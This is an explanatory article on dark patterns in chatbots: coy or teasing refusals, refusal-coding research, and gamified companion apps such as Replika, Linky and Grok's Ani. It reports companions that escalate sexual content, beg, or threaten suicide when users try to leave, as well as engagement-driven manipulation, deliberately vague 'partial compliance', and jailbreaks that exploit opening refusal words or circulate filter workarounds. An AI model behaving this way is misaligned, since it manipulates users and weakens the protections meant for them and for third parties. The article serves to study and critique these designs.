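# Dark patterns in chatbots: refusals that invite another try, and engagement design that weakens user protections

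## What dark patterns in chatbots are, and how a refusal can become one

A dark pattern is a design choice that steers people against their own interests or intentions by deceiving, pressuring or manipulating them. The term comes from web design, where a familiar example is a subscription that customers can start online but cancel only by phone. Chatbots can contain dark patterns in their buttons and menus and in what they write, including when they decline a request.

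Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's chatbot for the staff discount code, which it isn't allowed to share. A plain reply might read: "I can't share the staff code. Offers for customers are on the sale page." A coy one might read: "Ooh, cheeky! I really shouldn't. But I do have a soft spot for charmers, so try me again?"

Both replies are refusals because neither gives the customer the code. A refusal is a reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, so a reply that opens with "I can't" and then prints the code is not one. The two replies differ in what the customer learns about the limit. After the plain reply, the customer knows that the code is unavailable and where to look instead. The coy reply makes the limit seem to depend on how well the customer plays, and it ends by asking for another message. If its hint is false, the customer wastes time trying to win the code. If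 the hint is true, the shop had no real limit and was only delaying the customer.

The same wording does little harm when it concerns a discount code, but it can also be applied to a user protection. A user protection is any feature meant to keep users or third parties safe, such as a refusal, an age limit, a reminder to take a break, a referral to a crisis line, or a working exit.

### Where a refusal comes from

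Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a reply by repeating that prediction, usually with some randomness in the choice, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. The shop's chatbot generated the coy sentence this way, without anyone at the shop writing it in advance.

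A chatbot's refusals can come from its training, its system prompt or a separate filter. Developers first train the model on raw text, then fine-tune it with example replies and people's ratings of replies, which teaches it to decline certain requests. The company that runs the chatbot adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The system prompt can list forbidden topics and set the persona, which is the character, tone and backstory the chatbot adopts. A separate filter may also check the user's message or the draft reply and replace the reply with a stock message.

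The decision to refuse and the manner of refusing can come from different places. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of whether refusals could help creative writers, instructed a model to refuse any request and set the tone with a separate line of the same prompt. One tone was formal and apologetic, and others included angry, romantic and humorous ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines the wording itself by labelling the hedges, praise and sympathy inside refusals. A coy refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rules about what to refuse are faulty. Someone may have written a flirtatious persona for the rest of the conversation and forgotten that the chatbot would also refuse in that voice.

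This is most likely in companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies build around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can drop its persona in a refusal without losing much, because people don't come to it for the persona, as they do with a companion.

### What makes a pattern "dark"

Harry Brignull, a user-experience specialist, introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010 on a website called darkpatterns.org. He meant tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something or signing up. His first list had 12 types, including confirmshaming, which means making people feel guilty for declining an offer. The site, later renamed Deceptive Patterns, now uses that term to avoid language that might reinforce harmful stereotypes, according to its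 *About us* page. Both terms are still used, including by lawmakers, who tend to define them more narrowly than designers do.

"Deceptive" is a slightly misleading label for dark patterns, because many of them contain no lie. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research papers, regulators and legislation and found no element common to all of them. They also found that the definitions often didn't fit their own examples. Confirmshaming is done openly, and so is nagging, where an interface interrupts with the same request until the user gives in. A coy refusal such as "Try me again" is also open, since it invites another attempt, and the invitation can be sincere.

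Instead of a twentieth definition, Mathur and colleagues offered four grounds on which someone might object to a design:

- **Individual welfare.** The design benefits its maker at the user's expense, in money, privacy, or time and attention. The difficulty is the baseline, since all marketing shapes what people want to some degree.
- **Collective welfare.** The design harms competition, price transparency, trust in the market or society at large. Some games, for instance, encourage players to let the service spam their friends. The player may accept that trade, while the friends never agreed to it. This ground requires some way of weighing one group's costs against another's benefits.
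- **Regulatory objectives.** The design undermines something that a law sets out to achieve, such as meaningful consent to data collection. This is usually the easiest ground to turn into a measurement, but it borrows its moral force from the law in question.
- **Individual autonomy.** The design interferes with people's ability to act on their own reasons, even if the outcome happens to be good for them. Nearly every known dark pattern falls under this heading. Unfortunately a good deal of ordinary persuasive advertising does too.

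Individual welfare and autonomy are enough to explain what is wrong in the discount code example, where the shop uses up the customer's time and exploits their wish to be liked. They explain less when the user gets what they want. Someone who finally coaxes a chatbot into writing abuse about a classmate has lost nothing and may be pleased. The objection in that case is collective, because the limit existed to protect the classmate. Judging refusals only by whether users feel badly treated will miss these cases.

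### A map of chatbot patterns

The most complete attempt to apply the older catalogues to chatbots is *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington. Joshi and colleagues gathered hundreds of published dark patterns from across digital technology and removed those that did not apply to chatbots. They then worked out how each remaining pattern could appear in a conversation, looked for early examples in current products, and sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups. Their summary table has 33 rows, but four of them list two names each, which the counts below treat as separate patterns.

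| Group | Patterns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Promising that a secret is safe when company staff can read the chat |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Implying that the chatbot is a licensed therapist |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Rewarding users for logging in on consecutive days |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | Suggesting that a user who leaves is neglecting the chatbot |
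| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Sending a blurred picture that only paying users can open |

The smallest group has the most direct bearing on refusals. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days returned. An engagement loop is a repeating cycle of prompt, action and reward that brings the user back. A variable reward, which arrives unpredictably, works especially well because unpredictability tends to keep people trying. Joshi and colleagues point out that chatbots are inherently unpredictable. A refusal that hints that another try might work therefore has all the parts of a loop. The hint is the prompt, another try is the action, and the model's randomness may occasionally supply the reward.

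The CDT taxonomy lists dark patterns that are possible in chatbots but does not measure how common they are. It describes its examples as indicative, since a chatbot may answer differently the next time, and says there is no evidence behind it of companies using some of the patterns, such as showing advertisements to users at vulnerable moments. Researchers have measured how common dark patterns are in older technology much better. One survey that Mathur and colleagues cite found at least one dark pattern in more than 95 percent of the 200 most popular Android apps.

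The nearest equivalent for chatbots is DarkBench, a set of test prompts. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools for warning users about manipulation, reports that DarkBench found dark patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. The conversations were labelled by an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's replies), so the figure depends on how well the judge recognises tone. DarkBench covers six behaviours, including flattery and attempts to retain the user. Neither those six nor CDT's 37 patterns include a refusal that invites another try.

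### Whether anyone has to mean it

Eight of the 19 definitions of dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues compared involve the designer's intent. These definitions fit chatbots much less well than pre-ticked boxes, because somebody chose to tick the box, but perhaps nobody wrote the chatbot's offending sentence.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. One is imitation, since human writing contains plenty of manipulation and a model that learns from it learns that too. The other is optimisation. If developers train a system on approval, clicks or viewing time, and manipulation raises the score, training favours manipulation. The paper adds that such an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, and that designers remain responsible for making the system safe.

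Later work on chatbots has mostly shifted its focus from designers' intent to effects on users. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, count manipulative strategies as dark patterns "whether intentional or emergent" and look at their observable impact on users. Joshi and colleagues take the user's perspective for the same reason. A review of 28 studies by Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, also finds that chatbots show manipulative behaviour without malicious design. The review is weaker support than it sounds because a single reviewer did all the coding and this finding rests partly on Carroll and colleagues.

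A fair objection is that if intent does not matter, any clumsy reply might count as a dark pattern, and a company could be blamed for a single chance output. Joshi and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that platforms differ. When a pattern appears on one platform but not another, design choices are probably behind it, even if no designer chose the particular sentence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for intent, including the designers, the product and the user, and adds the foreseeable effect of the system, much as the law of negligence does. Foreseeability seems the most useful of these for refusals. One coy reply is an accident, but if a company's own logs are full of them and it changes nothing, keeping them has become a design choice.

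Legal scholars have proposed a further test based on who gains. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* argues that self-dealing makes a pattern dark, meaning that a company uses its control over the design to the detriment of someone vulnerable to it. A hint that brings the company another message or subscriber fits that description well, while one that brings it nothing is probably just bad writing. Both weaken the limit, so a tester should record the effect in either case and consider blame afterwards.

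### Three ways to weaken a protection

The wording of a refusal can weaken a protection, as the shop's coy reply does. The system withholds the code, but the reply suggests that it might not next time. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) records that users of companion apps trade ways around content filters on Reddit and congratulate one another when something works. This shows that some users would welcome such a hint. It does not show that coy wording causes people to try again, because these users may also see a flat refusal as a challenge.

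An interface can weaken a protection even when the wording is unobjectionable. ChatGPT has shown some users a pop-up suggesting a break after a long session. Joshi and colleagues observe that the button for continuing is large and black, while the option to leave is a line of small text reading "This was helpful". A paywall can similarly turn a refusal into a sales pitch. In a case Joshi and colleagues take from a 2024 complaint, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not open, then wrote, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The reply is a refusal because it withholds the pictures, but it also promotes the paid version.

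In other cases the user is the one who refuses. Someone says goodnight, turns down a sexual advance or tries to end a relationship with a companion, and the chatbot carries on regardless, so the user's ability to leave no longer protects them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions started unwanted sexual interactions or begged for love, and one produced a threat of suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study shows that this happens, but it can't show how often, because the sample was small and everyone in it was already in such a relationship.

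These failures need different fixes. Changing the persona will not fix a misleading button, and a chatbot that refuses requests firmly may still try to keep a user from leaving. Evidence about one failure also does not necessarily apply to another, which matters because few experiments isolate the wording of refusals.

### "Gamified refusal" as a working definition

A gamified refusal is one presented as a game, tease, dare or locked reward, so that the limit looks like something to beat. This is a working definition, and the term is not established. Much of the relevant evidence comes from related behaviour, such as streaks, sales prompts and chatbots that try to keep the conversation going when a user says goodbye.

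Some people will enjoy trying to get past a gamified refusal. In interviews with 34 adults under 30, Shi and colleagues found that most resisted replies they saw as manipulative, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them when they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Whether enjoyment excuses a gamified refusal depends on what the limit is for. If the limit protects nobody, the company can drop it and let people have what they asked for. But users' enjoyment doesn't justify making a game of a limit that protects a child, a third party or the user at a vulnerable moment.

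Two numbers help distinguish harmless wording from a limit that fails. The retry rate is the share of refusals after which the user makes the same request again, reworded or not. The session failure rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot eventually delivers the refused content, however many tries it took. If the shop's chatbot declines four times and gives up the code on the fifth, it has refused 80 percent of the requests, but the conversation still counts as a failure. If the retry rate is high and the session failure rate is zero, the hints that another try might work are false and only waste the customer's time.

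## How to tell a firm refusal from one that invites another try

A firm refusal gives the user no reason to think that asking again will help. A reply can withhold the content and still invite another try, as the coy shop chatbot's did when it withheld the discount code. "I really shouldn't be discussing this with you" sounds stern, but it suggests that the chatbot could discuss it. To judge a single reply, it helps to look separately at what the chatbot delivered, what reason it gave and what words it used.

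### Reading a refusal in three layers

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* provides a codebook for telling firm refusals from those that invite another try. The codebook's three layers draw on research into how people turn one another down. Doing so is delicate because a refusal can hurt the other person's pride.

In the first layer, the reader goes through the whole reply, then records whether it delivered all, some or none of what the user asked for, regardless of whether it claims to comply or refuse. Helpful material that the user didn't ask for doesn't count. For example, if someone asks for a person's private phone number and the chatbot lists public contact numbers instead, it hasn't complied. Only replies that deliver none of the requested content go on to the other two layers.

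The second layer records the reason for the refusal. A chatbot may give no reason, say it lacks the ability, cite its rules, or object that the request is harmful or wrong. If a reply contains several reasons, the reader picks the one closest to the words of refusal. "As an AI, I can't help with that" counts as giving no reason, because being an AI doesn't by itself explain the refusal.

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing matters because it shows the user what would have to change. Someone who learns that a chatbot has no access to live prices will probably look elsewhere. Someone who reads "my guidelines won't let me" may conclude that the chatbot is willing and only the guidelines prevent it from helping. These are guesses about how users react. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* raises the possibility that the reason affects whether people drop a request, distrust the model or rephrase, but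 the researchers studied only the replies, not their readers.

The third layer records the wording. An explicit refusal directly says no to the request, as in "I won't write that." An implicit one leaves the user to infer the answer, as in "I don't feel comfortable with this." The reader then marks any of 11 optional features that appear, such as apologies, hedges, sympathy, condemnation of the request and offers of other help. When in doubt, the reader leaves a feature unmarked.

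### How current models refuse

The researchers tried the scheme on 200 harmful prompts. They took 132 from SORRY-Bench, a standard test of refusals, and 68 from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and spread them over 14 kinds of harm. They sent every prompt to 16 models, which gave 3,200 replies. (The 16 include four models twice, once with and once without extended reasoning before the answer.)

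Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the replies. They agreed on every label in the first two layers, and their average Cohen's kappa for the third was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, then labelled all 3,200 replies. It matched the human label for delivery on 95 of the 100 checked replies, and the human label for the reason on 72 of the 77 refusals among them. It was less reliable on some subtler features of wording, so the percentages for those features are rougher.

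The models complied with 21 percent of the harmful requests, 17 percent fully and 4 percent partly. Providers' filters blocked another 2 percent, and the models refused the remaining 77 percent or so in their own words. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often, at 8 percent, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning most often, at 38 percent.

Nine in ten of the refusals were explicit. About 70 percent gave ethical reasons, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited rules and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. Many also condemned the request as harmful, inappropriate or otherwise wrong. The share that did so averaged about 64 percent across the 16 models, ranging from 4 percent for GPT-4o to 91 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, compared with at most 4 percent for those from early 2026.

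None of the 16 models hedged. This seems encouraging, because a hedge such as "I may not be able to do that" is the closest thing in the scheme to a hint that another try might work. The result is weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because the study describes no persona prompts and sent each request only once. The same models might refuse quite differently in character or on the fifth request. The human coders also found no hedges in their validation sample, so the study did not test whether the judge would recognise one.

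### Four codes for refusals that keep the matter open

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* has no code for teasing, dares or hints of reward. The four codes below are proposed additions to cover these. They don't appear in any published codebook, and nobody has yet checked whether two readers would apply them the same way.

| Code | Mark it when the reply | Don't mark it when the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to retry | Suggests that the same request might succeed later or in other words | Offers different help, or states a real condition such as logging in |
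| Challenge | Treats the limit as a test of the user's skill, charm or persistence | Encourages the user to do the task without the chatbot |
| Promised reward | Hints that the withheld content, or something better, will follow further effort, time or payment | States plainly what a feature costs or when it becomes available |
| Persona's mood | Blames the refusal on how the character feels at the moment | Describes a fixed role, such as "I only answer questions about recipes" |

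Without the third column, the codes would also apply to many good replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 55 percent of refusals offered to help with something else, which also invites another message. The difference is whether the chatbot invites a new request or another try at the one it refused.

Suppose a newspaper's puzzle chatbot plays a pirate, and a reader asks it for the answers to tomorrow's crossword. Here are four possible replies:

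| Reply | Delivered | Reason | Wording | Extra codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share tomorrow's answers because the paper doesn't release them until 6 a.m. Would you like a hint for today's puzzle?" | Nothing | Rules | Explicit, offers other help | None |
| "I can't possibly tell you that one across is 'orchid'." | One answer | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| "Many have tried to pry those answers out of me, matey. Think you can do better?" | Nothing | None | Implicit | Challenge, invitation to retry |
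| "Not tonight, I'm in a foul temper. Cheer me up and there may be treasure in it for you." | Nothing | None | Implicit | Persona's mood, promised reward, invitation to retry |

Only the reply that gives the release time is firm, because nothing the user types will make the answers available sooner. The "orchid" reply gives away part of the crossword, although a program that searched for "I can't" would probably count it as a refusal.

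Under the published scheme, the dare, the foul temper and "Hmm, I'd rather not" would all count as implicit refusals without a reason. The foul temper is a particularly weak limit because moods pass, and the pirate has just explained how to improve this one. The dare gives no instructions, but it presents persistence as part of the fun.

These codes describe what a reply suggests, which may not be true. A tester has to ask repeatedly to find out whether the pirate would give in. A reply such as "I don't think I can do that" fits none of the four codes but is still weak, so the original code for hedges remains useful.

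### Which refusals people like

Most research on reactions to refusals measures whether people like them. An early example is *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which had about 105 participants. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that explained or redirected.

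Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the styles more carefully in a larger experiment, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Each of 480 people in the United States judged eight replies, giving 3,840 judgements. Participants received a neutral question, such as a request for classic jokes, and a benign or malicious motive to imagine. They then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings for each style differed from those for a full answer.

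| Style of refusal | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with no reason | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.98 |
| With an explanation | −2.68 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| With an offer of related help | −2.74 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Vague general information | −1.41 | +1.11 | −1.21 |

A full answer scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, and a direct refusal scored about 2. Explaining the refusal or offering related help raised the refusal's score by less than a point. The imagined motive made hardly any difference to most ratings once the researchers accounted for how well the reply met expectations.

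The refusal style that participants liked best hides the limit. Zheng and colleagues call it "partial compliance", by which they mean a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague" and never mentions that anything is missing, not one that delivers part of what the user asked for. A user who receives it could reasonably assume that the chatbot misunderstood and ask again for the details. It is also a strange style to recommend to a designer who is trying to avoid deceptive patterns. The chatbot could say openly which part it is leaving out, but that would be a different reply from the one participants liked.

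People who weren't role-playing also disliked refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Ordinary replies won 36 percent of their comparisons, refusals that cited a technical limitation won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. Ethical refusals won 4 percent of their comparisons with ordinary replies.

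The ethical refusals differed in the prompts they answered as well as in their moralising. A moderation filter had not flagged about 70 percent of those prompts, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so voters may have been objecting to unnecessary refusals as much as to their tone. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time on flagged prompts and 7 percent on the others. Length also seems to help. Pasch found that an increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal went with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, while a similar increase in how closely the wording matched the prompt went with only 1.6 points. Longer refusals often contain reasons and alternatives, so this doesn't show that length alone helps.

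Explaining refusals may also help less when a system refuses more often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers from a system that refused twice, four times or never. The system refused for lack of knowledge, not for safety. Some refusals said only that it was unable to answer, while others added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. With two refusals, adding the reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be chance.

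Participants in the same experiment were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a refusal was right, and it might be an equally poor measure of whether the refusal was firm.

### Whether people ask again

The experiments by Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues used prewritten replies, so participants could not press for a different answer. Pasch had access to longer conversations but left them out, partly because follow-up messages might include attempts to get around a model's limits. That was sensible for measuring satisfaction with a single reply, but it excluded the behaviour that matters most here, which is users trying again after a refusal.

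Ratings of a refusal can't show whether users will accept it, because people who like a refusal could be either more or less likely to stop asking. A user who feels respected may drop the matter or keep asking because the chatbot seems friendly, while frustration may lead a user to leave or to rephrase the request. Participants who are only imagining a motive also have little reason to persist, unlike someone who badly wants the content.

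*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of conversation logs from 15 models, comes closest to measuring what users do after a refusal. Because replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. This let Kireyev match prompts on their content and a risk score, then compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison is fair only if nothing else about the prompts affects both the model's decision and the user's persistence. For example, a determined user might word a request in a way that the matching misses.

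Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made another message less likely, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, GPT-3.5 Turbo in a set of riskier conversations, another message was 8 points more likely after a refusal, though the margin of error ran from 6 points less likely to 22 points more likely. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who were retrying the refused request.

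So refusals can drive some people away while others persist, and the balance depends partly on who is using the chatbot. The study doesn't measure how often people retry, because it counts any second message, including a new topic, a complaint or even an empty message. It also groups all refusals together, whatever their wording. But Kireyev points out that the method would work for other features that vary by chance, such as hedging. A company could use its own logs to compare coy and plain refusals of nearly identical requests, and count how often users repeat the request. That would address the question much more directly than another satisfaction survey.

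Plain wording may not do well in such a comparison. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) warns that a refusal repeated word for word leads to a dead end, where the user either escalates or stops. It recommends following the refusal with something that moves the conversation on, such as acknowledging the user's view or suggesting a next step. A chatbot can do this without reopening the request, because a firm refusal can be reworded as long as the decision stays the same.

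### The case for joking

There is a good argument against banning playful refusals, even though a ban would be the simplest way to avoid gamified ones. Conventional training teaches a model to begin a refusal with a phrase such as "I cannot", and much of the model's safety can come to depend on those first few words. If the reply begins differently, the model may produce the harmful content. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this weakness in *HumorReject* by training models to answer harmful requests with jokes.

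The researchers needed only 400 training examples. For 200 harmful requests, they paired a harmless joke written by GPT-4o with a harmful reply and trained the model to prefer the joke. For 200 ordinary requests, they trained it to prefer a normal answer to a joke. They tested the model, a version of Llama 3 8B, on 100 harmful requests before and after the training. Before, it explicitly refused 96 percent of them and gave a safe reply to 97 percent. Afterwards, it explicitly refused only 2 percent and joked in reply to 95 percent, and all its replies were safe.

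The advantage was larger when someone was trying to defeat the model. Against five attacks that exploit the reliance on opening words, joking raised the average share of safe replies from 63 to 99 percent for Llama and from 7 to 97 percent for a Mistral model. Against another family of attacks, it raised Llama's share from 41 to 84 percent, although a rival training method reached 89. An LLM judge scored the replies. In these models, at least, joking refusals blocked harmful content as well as ordinary ones did, and often much better.

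Another reason for a lighter tone is that a lecture can shame people who are already distressed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, about 40 percent of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Some attempts at sympathy were also insulting because they implied that the user was mentally ill. The researchers suggest that people who feel condemned may contest the refusal. If so, a moralising refusal could lead users to keep trying, just as a dare could. The researchers did not test this, but it is plausible.

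Tone can also affect whether people take in the reason. Of the 22 creative writers in *Beyond Compliance*, some wanted the chatbot to behave like a tool and thought playful language unnecessary, while others preferred something closer to a caring friend. Some would not consider the content of a refusal if the tone was wrong. The sample is small and the requests were harmless, so the study gives reason to expect that tastes differ but doesn't justify joking with everyone.

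### Jokes that close the matter

Wu and colleagues show that a joke can keep harmful content out of a reply, but not that users understand the joke as a refusal. They instructed GPT-4o to avoid explicit rejections when it wrote the training jokes. When someone asked their model for instructions for a bomb, it offered a recipe for "Laughing Powder" made of tickles and giggles. This reply is safe, and most people would understand that the model was refusing. But it never states a limit, so a user could take it as a misunderstanding or the start of a game. That confusion seems much more likely when the request is less obviously dangerous and the user has an innocent purpose.

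One way to check whether a humorous refusal is firm is to delete the joke and read what remains. In *Beyond Compliance*, the humorous refusals are usually still clear without the joke. In one, the chatbot greets the user as "plot architect" and claims that its "creativity circuits" have fainted, but it also says that it can't build story outlines for the request and suggests other activities. The comic excuse is still a weakness, because circuits that have fainted might recover, and many users know that chatbots routinely write story outlines. The joke would be safer if it accompanied the true reason.

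The pirate could pass the same check and stay in character by saying, "Tomorrow's answers stay in the chest until 6 a.m., matey, and no sweet talk will open it sooner. Fancy a hint for today's?" None of the four codes applies, even though a locked chest sounds like a promised reward, because the reply gives the real release time, rules out persuasion and offers something else to do. "Think you can do better?" fails because, once the joke is deleted, nothing tells the user where the limit is.

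A refusal that challenges the user can still be firm if the challenge is to do something without the chatbot. Some of the writers in *Beyond Compliance* liked confrontational refusals, and one said that such a reply could make them "want to take up the challenge". The study links this to reconsidering when to use AI and when to rely on other resources, not to getting past the refusal. For example, "I bet you can solve one across without me" encourages the user to go back to the crossword, while "I bet you can't get it out of me" invites them to keep asking the pirate.

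## How levels, streaks, unlocks and paywalls turn a limit into a goal

An app can make a limit look like something to beat by showing the user a locked item and a way to earn it, even if the chatbot says nothing coy. If a costume stays locked until level 5, the user learns that "no" means "not yet" and that more chatting will help unlock it.

Locking chatbot content behind a level, streak or payment is ordinary game design if the lock exists only to make the game more fun or to bring in money. It becomes a gamified refusal when the lock takes the place of a user protection. The test is whether meeting the condition removes the reason for the limit. If a chatbot withholds crossword answers because the newspaper doesn't release them until 6 a.m., waiting until then is a sensible condition. But if sexual content is off limits to children, requiring a relationship level is useless, because a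 14-year-old can reach that level by chatting for forty hours.

### How each mechanic works

Relationship levels measure a user's progress with a character. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps and found levels in three of them: Replika, Linky and Paradot. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Levels can weaken limits on sexual content by making access depend on how much someone has chatted rather than on whether they should see it. They also make a character's reluctance seem temporary.

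Streaks reward use on consecutive days. Joshi and colleagues describe a Replika streak that encourages users to log in every day for a week, with a reward they can spend on clothes or furniture for the companion or on changing its personality. A streak works against any protection that depends on stopping, such as a break reminder or a user's own decision to take a day off, because users who stop lose progress toward the reward.

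Unlockable clothing and content give users a reason to pursue levels and streaks. These rewards also weaken refusals more directly than the other mechanics do. If a chatbot declines a user's request for a character to undress, but the app lists the same scene as a reward for a higher level, the user has good reason to treat the refusal as part of the game.

Linky offers variable rewards, which depend on chance, through slot-machine games and "gacha" games, in which users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity. A chatbot can have the same effect without these games because its replies already vary, and Joshi and colleagues note that a company could amplify the effect by making them more random. The protection most at risk is a refusal that sometimes fails, because if one attempt in ten succeeds, the user has a reason to keep trying after each refusal.

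Push notifications let an app keep contacting people after they close it. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for switching notifications on. Suggestive notifications can also bypass a content limit by sending such material to someone who never asked for it.

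Charging for a feature is not a dark pattern in itself, but a paid tier undermines a protection if users can pay to get past it. The company then earns money from users who want to do what the limit was supposed to prevent. Companion apps can add emotional pressure to the sale. Replika, for instance, shows the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens.

Apps often combine these mechanics. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription screen, so a user who comes back each day to collect it is likely to see the subscription offer each time.

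### What the audit of five apps counted

Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps and kept those that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise characters. They chose the five of these with the most users, which also included HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app and recorded the screen. The script covered signing up, using the app for free, and using it after buying in-app currency and a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 and 25 hours to see which notifications arrived.

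The whole team annotated the recordings from the first stage. For the later stages, two people annotated each app independently and then compared notes. The second annotator was there to catch what the first had missed, so they did not aim for full agreement. The team counted an interface as a dark pattern if it changed the user's choices or the flow of information in a way that benefited the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended.

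The annotators recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned information that was unclear, missing, delayed, false or misleading. Another 100 concerned choices, and 53 percent of those presented the options unequally, such as with a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X". The table leaves out the other 89, which fitted neither group and included pop-up advertisements and features that might encourage users to disclose personal information.

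| App | Levels | Daily login reward | Information patterns | Choice patterns | Objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | No | No | 14 | 21 | 2 |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Nomi | No | No | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| Replika | Yes | Yes | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 3 apps | 3 apps | 87 | 100 | 32 |

The table doesn't show that games are the main problem. A company could remove every level and streak from its app and still have many dark patterns. Nomi has no levels, games or shops, yet it has slightly more information and choice patterns than Linky, which has slot machines. Replika has the most of both kinds and no erotica annotations.

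The totals are a poor ranking of harm, however, because a small "X" counts as much as a false claim about what a subscription includes. The annotators also disagreed about whether some common designs, including features that unlock at a certain level, were dark patterns. Disagreement in the open-ended group was about 12 percent, twice the average.

The erotica figures depend partly on the tester having registered as male and asked for female characters, although sexual content began to appear before the tester stated a preference. More importantly, the tester was a new user in November 2025 and sent only a few messages to each character. The audit therefore shows that levels exist and what they are advertised as offering, but not how a character behaves after weeks of play.

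### Grok's companions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows more clearly what the higher levels contain. In July 2025 xAI added two animated companions. Ani was a flirtatious young woman drawn in an anime style, and Rudi was a red panda who told children's stories and had a foul-mouthed alter ego called Bad Rudi.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reports that users unlocked more sexual content as they progressed through Ani's levels, including the ability to strip Ani down to lingerie. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani* describes an affection score from −10 to +15, divided into five levels, with exclusive replies and animations at the top. The guide comes from a software vendor's blog, so the exact numbers are less certain than the existence of the levels.

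Some users looked for a shortcut in the week of the launch. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records a post from 14 July 2025 whose author claimed to have found a way into a "LVL 5" mode and shared a prompt for getting Ani to change clothes. The score gave users a named target, but it may not have caused this behavior, since people also trade ways around filters that have no levels.

With most chatbots, outsiders have to guess whether the behaviour they see was intended, but some of xAI's instructions for Grok became public. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes the instructions for Ani, which describe the character as "codependent" and tell it to "be explicit and initiate". xAI also wrote the escalation into the instructions, directing Ani to "go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories, after a certain amount of engagement.

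404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and several other characters. The prompt for a conspiracy theorist included the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." This is direct evidence of an engagement goal in that persona, though not in Ani's. A copy of Ani's prompt on a blog, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, lists likes, such as "nerdy" passions, and dislikes, such as small talk that goes nowhere. If these affect the score, they are in effect rules for how users gain or lose points.

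The game was easy to ignore, at least at first. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* reports that Ani flirted no matter how little enthusiasm the reviewer showed, but would eventually join in on any topic, including a ranking of the Teletubbies. Adults who did not want the sexual content could steer away from it, but there was a more serious concern about who else could access it.

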